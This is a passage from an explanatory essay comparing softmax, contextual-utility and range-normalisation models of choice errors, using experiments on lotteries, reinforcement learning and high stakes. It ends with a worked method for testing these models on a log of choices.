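The alternative model measures the strength of a preference in money, as the premium that would make a worse option as good as the best one, and applies random errors to that premium. Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the premium, so the model doesn't depend on the units of utility, but it does depend on the size of the stakes. For a risk-neutral person, multiplying all the prizes by 10 multiplies the premium by 10 and makes mistakes rarer.

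Keffert and Schweizer also show that fixing beta can compress estimates of risk aversion into a narrow range. This happened when they fitted an ordinary expected-utility model to existing data and assumed the same error size for everyone. When they let the error size differ between people, the estimates mostly agreed with those from other models.

### Why two options do not produce a fixed error rate

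With two actions, relative advantages give a fixed error rate because the two Q-values are the ends of the range. In contextual utility, the ends of the range are single outcomes, and a lottery's expected utility usually lies somewhere between them. Wilcox gives an example with three lotteries and a person who cares only about the average payoff. Lottery C pays between 0 and 200 and averages 162, D pays between 100 and 300 and averages 160, and E pays between 100 and 400 and averages 150. The last two columns give the probability of choosing the better lottery.

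| Choice | Difference | Range of outcomes | Contextual utility, λ = 100 | Relative advantages, odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or D | 2 | 300 | 66.1% | 99% |
| D or E | 10 | 300 | 96.6% | 99% |
| C or E | 12 | 400 | 95.3% | 99% |

The person chooses C over E slightly less reliably than D over E, although the difference is larger, because the range is wider.

If both options were guaranteed amounts of money, contextual utility would also predict a fixed error rate. Wilcox treats choices with a plainly better option separately, giving them a small, constant chance of error.

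To use contextual utility in a Markov decision process, one could divide the difference between two Q-values by the range of total returns the two actions could produce. This would help if outcomes were uncertain, as with a robot that sometimes slips. On the three-by-three board, each action followed by optimal play leads to exactly one return, so the range equals the difference between the Q-values and the error rate is again constant.

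### Fit and prediction

Wilcox tested the model on an experiment by John Hey and Chris Orme, in which 80 people chose between lotteries with prizes of £0, £10, £20 and £30. Each lottery used only three of the four prizes. He first fitted several models to 12,000 choices from three such sets of prizes. He then refitted them to the two sets that included £0 and £10, and predicted the choices in the third set, which had prizes of £10, £20 and £30. This was a hard test because people took the safer lottery 76 per cent of the time in the first two sets but only 38 per cent in the third, although the lotteries used the same probabilities.

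The table gives log-likelihoods, where a number closer to zero means a better fit. In the random-preference model, a person's utility function varies from one choice to the next.

| Model | Fit to all three sets | Prediction of the third set |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual utility | −5,297 | −2,303 |
| Softmax on expected utility | −5,311 | −2,409 |
| Random preferences | −5,348 | −2,357 |
| Probability proportional to a power of expected utility | −5,449 | −2,373 |

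Contextual utility's advantage over softmax in prediction is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), although its advantage in fit could easily be (p = 0.24). The predictive advantage is modest for any single choice. Across the 4,000 choices in the third set, the geometric mean of the probabilities that contextual utility gave to the chosen option was 56.2 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for softmax and 50 per cent for guessing.

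Contextual utility also ranked first when Wilcox replaced expected utility with a theory in which people distort probabilities. Excluding the power model, which fitted badly, this replacement improved the log-likelihood of the predictions by at most 21 points, while changing the model of errors changed it by up to 113.

These results favour a scale that depends on the outcomes at hand over one fixed scale for all choices. They don't show what happens at high stakes, because no prize was above £30. Contextual utility predicts that raising the stakes by multiplying every prize by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged for some common utility functions, including the square root. Wilcox therefore warns that higher pay may be a weak way to get people to choose more carefully, and suggests narrowing the range of outcomes instead.

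### Which assumptions behind softmax hold up

Economists call the softmax model "logit". Breitmoser (2018), in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit*, derives it from four assumptions about choice probabilities and reviews the evidence for each:

| Assumption | Meaning | Breitmoser's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The odds between two options do not depend on which others are available | Holds, except mainly in experiments about similar options |
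| Translation invariance | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | Holds |
| Context independence | Two options with given utilities have the same odds in every context | Fails, because errors adapt to the range of utilities |
| Presentation independence | Only an option's utility matters | Fails, because order, labels and round numbers also matter |

As evidence for translation invariance, he cites findings that people's income and wealth have no effect on their behaviour in experiments after controlling for age, education and gender. He also concludes that choices are invariant to scale, which softmax with a fixed beta does not allow. Surveys of experiments found that the amount of money at stake made no difference in three standard games about sharing and trust. Brain recordings also show that neurons that represent value adjust to the range of values on offer.

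Breitmoser then replaces context independence with a weaker assumption that applies only between contexts with the same utility range. Adding scale invariance gives contextual logit, a softmax with beta divided by the range. This range covers every option the context could offer, including options missing from a particular choice. Removing an option from a choice therefore doesn't change the odds between the others, and when a choice has only two options, they aren't automatically the two ends of the range. Treating a whole task as the context makes contextual logit close to normalising once per task.

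The evidence for scale invariance is indirect. In one of the games, a person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. If people give away the same share of a large sum as of a small one, their preferences about sharing are stable, but this doesn't show how often they make mistakes. Breitmoser also has to assume that multiplying the money multiplies the utility, as it does in the utility functions researchers usually fit to these games. The support for independence of irrelevant alternatives comes partly from a lack of tests, since he notes that economists generally avoid redundant options in their experiments. For his claim that choices are consistent when the range is the same, he cites statistical evidence only from Wilcox's own work in 2008 and 2015, so it is not independent confirmation.

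### Relative value in learning

Psychologists have tested the effect of range more directly, by letting people learn what options are worth. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people choose repeatedly between symbols that always appeared in the same pairs. In one pair, the better symbol paid €1 with a probability of 75 per cent and the worse one with a probability of 25 per cent. Another pair had the same probabilities but paid 10 cents. Two further pairs involved losses of the same sizes.

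The average difference between the two symbols was 50 cents in the €1 pair and 5 cents in the 10-cent pair. A softmax agent that knows these values and picks the better symbol 70 per cent of the time in the 10-cent pair would pick it 99.98 per cent of the time in the €1 pair. People chose better when more money was at stake, but only by 10 percentage points in one experiment and 5 in another. Part of the gap between the softmax prediction and people's choices could be because people were still learning, but a model that learned absolute values by trial and error also predicted too large an effect, while a model that learned fully relative values predicted too small an effect.

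The researchers then recombined the symbols into new pairs. The better symbol from the 10-cent pair was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol from the €1 pair was worth 25 cents. Across all the new pairs, people chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71 per cent of the times it appeared and the 25-cent symbol only 41 per cent. They also preferred the 7.5-cent symbol when the two appeared together. No model in which the best action is always the most likely can explain this preference. That includes relative advantages computed from the true values, which would give the 25-cent symbol a score of 1 and the 7.5-cent symbol a score of 0.

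Explaining the mistaken preferences requires assuming that people learn distorted values. Bavard and colleagues got the best fit from a model in which the learner experiences each reward as a weighted average of its absolute and relative values. The weight on the relative value, from 0 (no adaptation) to 1 (full adaptation), averaged 0.50. It was 0.34 in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second, where people sometimes also saw what the rejected symbol would have given them. A model that learned absolute values and normalised them only when choosing fitted worse. Partial adaptation in behaviour may therefore reflect the person's beliefs, in which case modelling it as a change to the softmax formula would misrepresent it.

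They also tested a model in which €1 feels less than ten times as good as 10 cents. It predicted accuracy during learning as well as the mixed model did, and only the results from the recombined pairs distinguished the two. A weak effect of stakes is therefore not enough to show that people normalise.

*The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) reports a later series of eight experiments, with 500 people, to test which kind of normalisation people use. The range rule applies the formula for relative advantages to outcomes instead of Q-values. The rival rule divides each outcome by the sum of all the outcomes in the set. Average payoffs ran from 14 to 50 points in narrow-range sets and from 14 to 86 in wide-range sets. In the first experiment, people were about equally accurate in both kinds of set, as full scale invariance would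 predict.

The recombined choices again showed only partial adaptation. People were less likely to choose an option worth 50 if it had been the middle of a wide set than if it had been the top of a narrow one, which supports the range rule. But they still chose the options worth 86 more often than the top options from the narrow sets, so they had kept some information about absolute value. People did not seem to value options from sets of three less than equally good options from pairs, which is evidence against dividing by the sum. The range rule was not quite right either, because people chose middle options almost as rarely as the worst ones.

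Another explanation is that people care about something besides the money. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* compares range adaptation with an intrinsic-reward model, in which learners add a reward of their own to the one they receive. In one comparison, the researchers estimated that the intrinsic-reward model best described 50 per cent of participants and range adaptation 39 per cent. If the intrinsic-reward model is right, what looks like a normalised choice rule is part of what the person wants, and an observer should include it in the reward function. Habit may also play a role, since people choose the better symbol of each pair many times before the symbols are recombined. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* attributes some biases in such tasks to repetition.

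Researchers have found similar biases in rodents, birds and insects. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in language models given an adapted version of a human learning task, but that test is from January 2024, so it shows little about current models. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) notes that in people the size of the bias depends on the feedback, the order of the trials and how the experimenter describes the task. A degree of adaptation measured in one task may therefore not apply to another.

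### Very high stakes

The most direct test is to raise the stakes by a large factor. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered 1,236 students in Nairobi a bonus for correct answers to problems that people often get wrong. The bonus was either 130 Kenyan shillings or 13,000, which was more than the median participant's monthly income. The problems included estimating the chance that a patient with a positive test is ill, choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule, and answering questions whose obvious answer is wrong.

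The higher bonus made people spend 39 per cent more time on the problems. On the trick questions, the share of correct answers rose from 38 to 48 per cent. There was no statistically significant improvement in the other five tasks. The data rule out a gain of more than 3 percentage points on the abstract version of the card problem, but on the easier version of the medical problem they rule out only a gain of more than 18 points. Sixty-eight researchers and students had predicted that performance would improve by about 25 per cent.

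A softmax agent that errs 40 per cent of the time when choosing between two options at the lower bonus would almost never err at the higher one. So if softmax describes this kind of mistake, a model that uses absolute returns with a fixed beta is badly wrong.

The students' mistakes are probably of a different kind. A softmax agent knows which action is better and sometimes fails to take it, but most of these students seem not to have known the right answer. Their average confidence ratings ranged from 4.6 to 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, and the higher bonus hardly changed them. More money cannot help someone who confidently holds a false belief. The higher bonus helped most with the trick questions, where a person who stops to check can see that the obvious answer is wrong. The extra time students spent also suggests that people take more care when more is at stake, as defenders of absolute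 returns would expect, though the effect is far weaker than a softmax with a fixed beta predicts.

Enke and colleagues also cite experiments in which high stakes changed behaviour considerably. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. At high stakes, people played more as selfish, rational players would. This conflicts with the surveys that Breitmoser cites, which found no effect of stakes in the same game. The result is also weak evidence about mistakes, because a player who rejects an unfair offer may be doing so deliberately, and gives up more money by rejecting it as the sum grows.

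### Running the check on one's own data

A modeller can test for the same effects in a log of choices, again using rewards known from outside the fitted model.

1. Compute the Q-values from these known rewards. For each state, record the gap between the best action and the next best, and the range from the best to the worst.
2. Group the two-action states by gap and compare the error rates, which should be equal if relative advantages are right.
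3. Among states with three or more actions, compare those that have the same gap between the top two actions but different ranges. Count only the choices of those two actions. If the odds move towards even as the range widens, the agent is judging the gap relative to the options at hand.
4. Fit each model to some of the tasks and compare their predictions for another task with different stakes.

Suppose an agent makes 54 mistakes in 200 two-action choices where the actions' values differ by 1, and 30 mistakes in 200 choices where they differ by 4. The error rate falls from 27 to 15 per cent as the gap grows, so a model with a fixed error rate is wrong. But a softmax model fitted to the first group predicts an error rate of only 1.8 per cent in the second. The fixed rate of 27 per cent predicts the second group better, with a log-likelihood of −93 compared with −123 for softmax.

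A modeller who finds such an intermediate result can estimate how strong the effect is. One simple way is to let the log odds of the better action over the worse grow with a power of the gap d:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{better})}{P(\text{worse})} = b\,d^{\kappa}$$

The error rate is fixed when κ = 0, and the model is softmax when κ = 1. Changing the units of the reward changes b but not κ. In the example, κ is about 0.4, so the predicted error rate for a gap of 16 is 4.6 per cent. The modeller can check this prediction on choices not used in the fit.

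The held-out data should be a whole task rather than a random sample of choices, because within one task a softmax model and a model with one scale per task fit equally well. Wilcox likewise had to compare several sets of prizes, since contextual utility and softmax are equivalent for each person on any single set.

Finally, the modeller should compare error rates separately for each person, or use a model that allows people to differ. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows how pooled data can mislead. In an experiment on snacks, 84 per cent of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58 per cent favoured M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61 per cent favoured KitKat over Fruit Snacks. If one softmax agent had made these choices, the last figure would be above 84 per cent, because the gap in value between KitKat and Fruit Snacks would be the largest of the three. But a group of people who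 never make a mistake could produce the same figures if 39 per cent of them like Fruit Snacks best. An observer who treated the group as one agent would count their choices of Fruit Snacks as errors.
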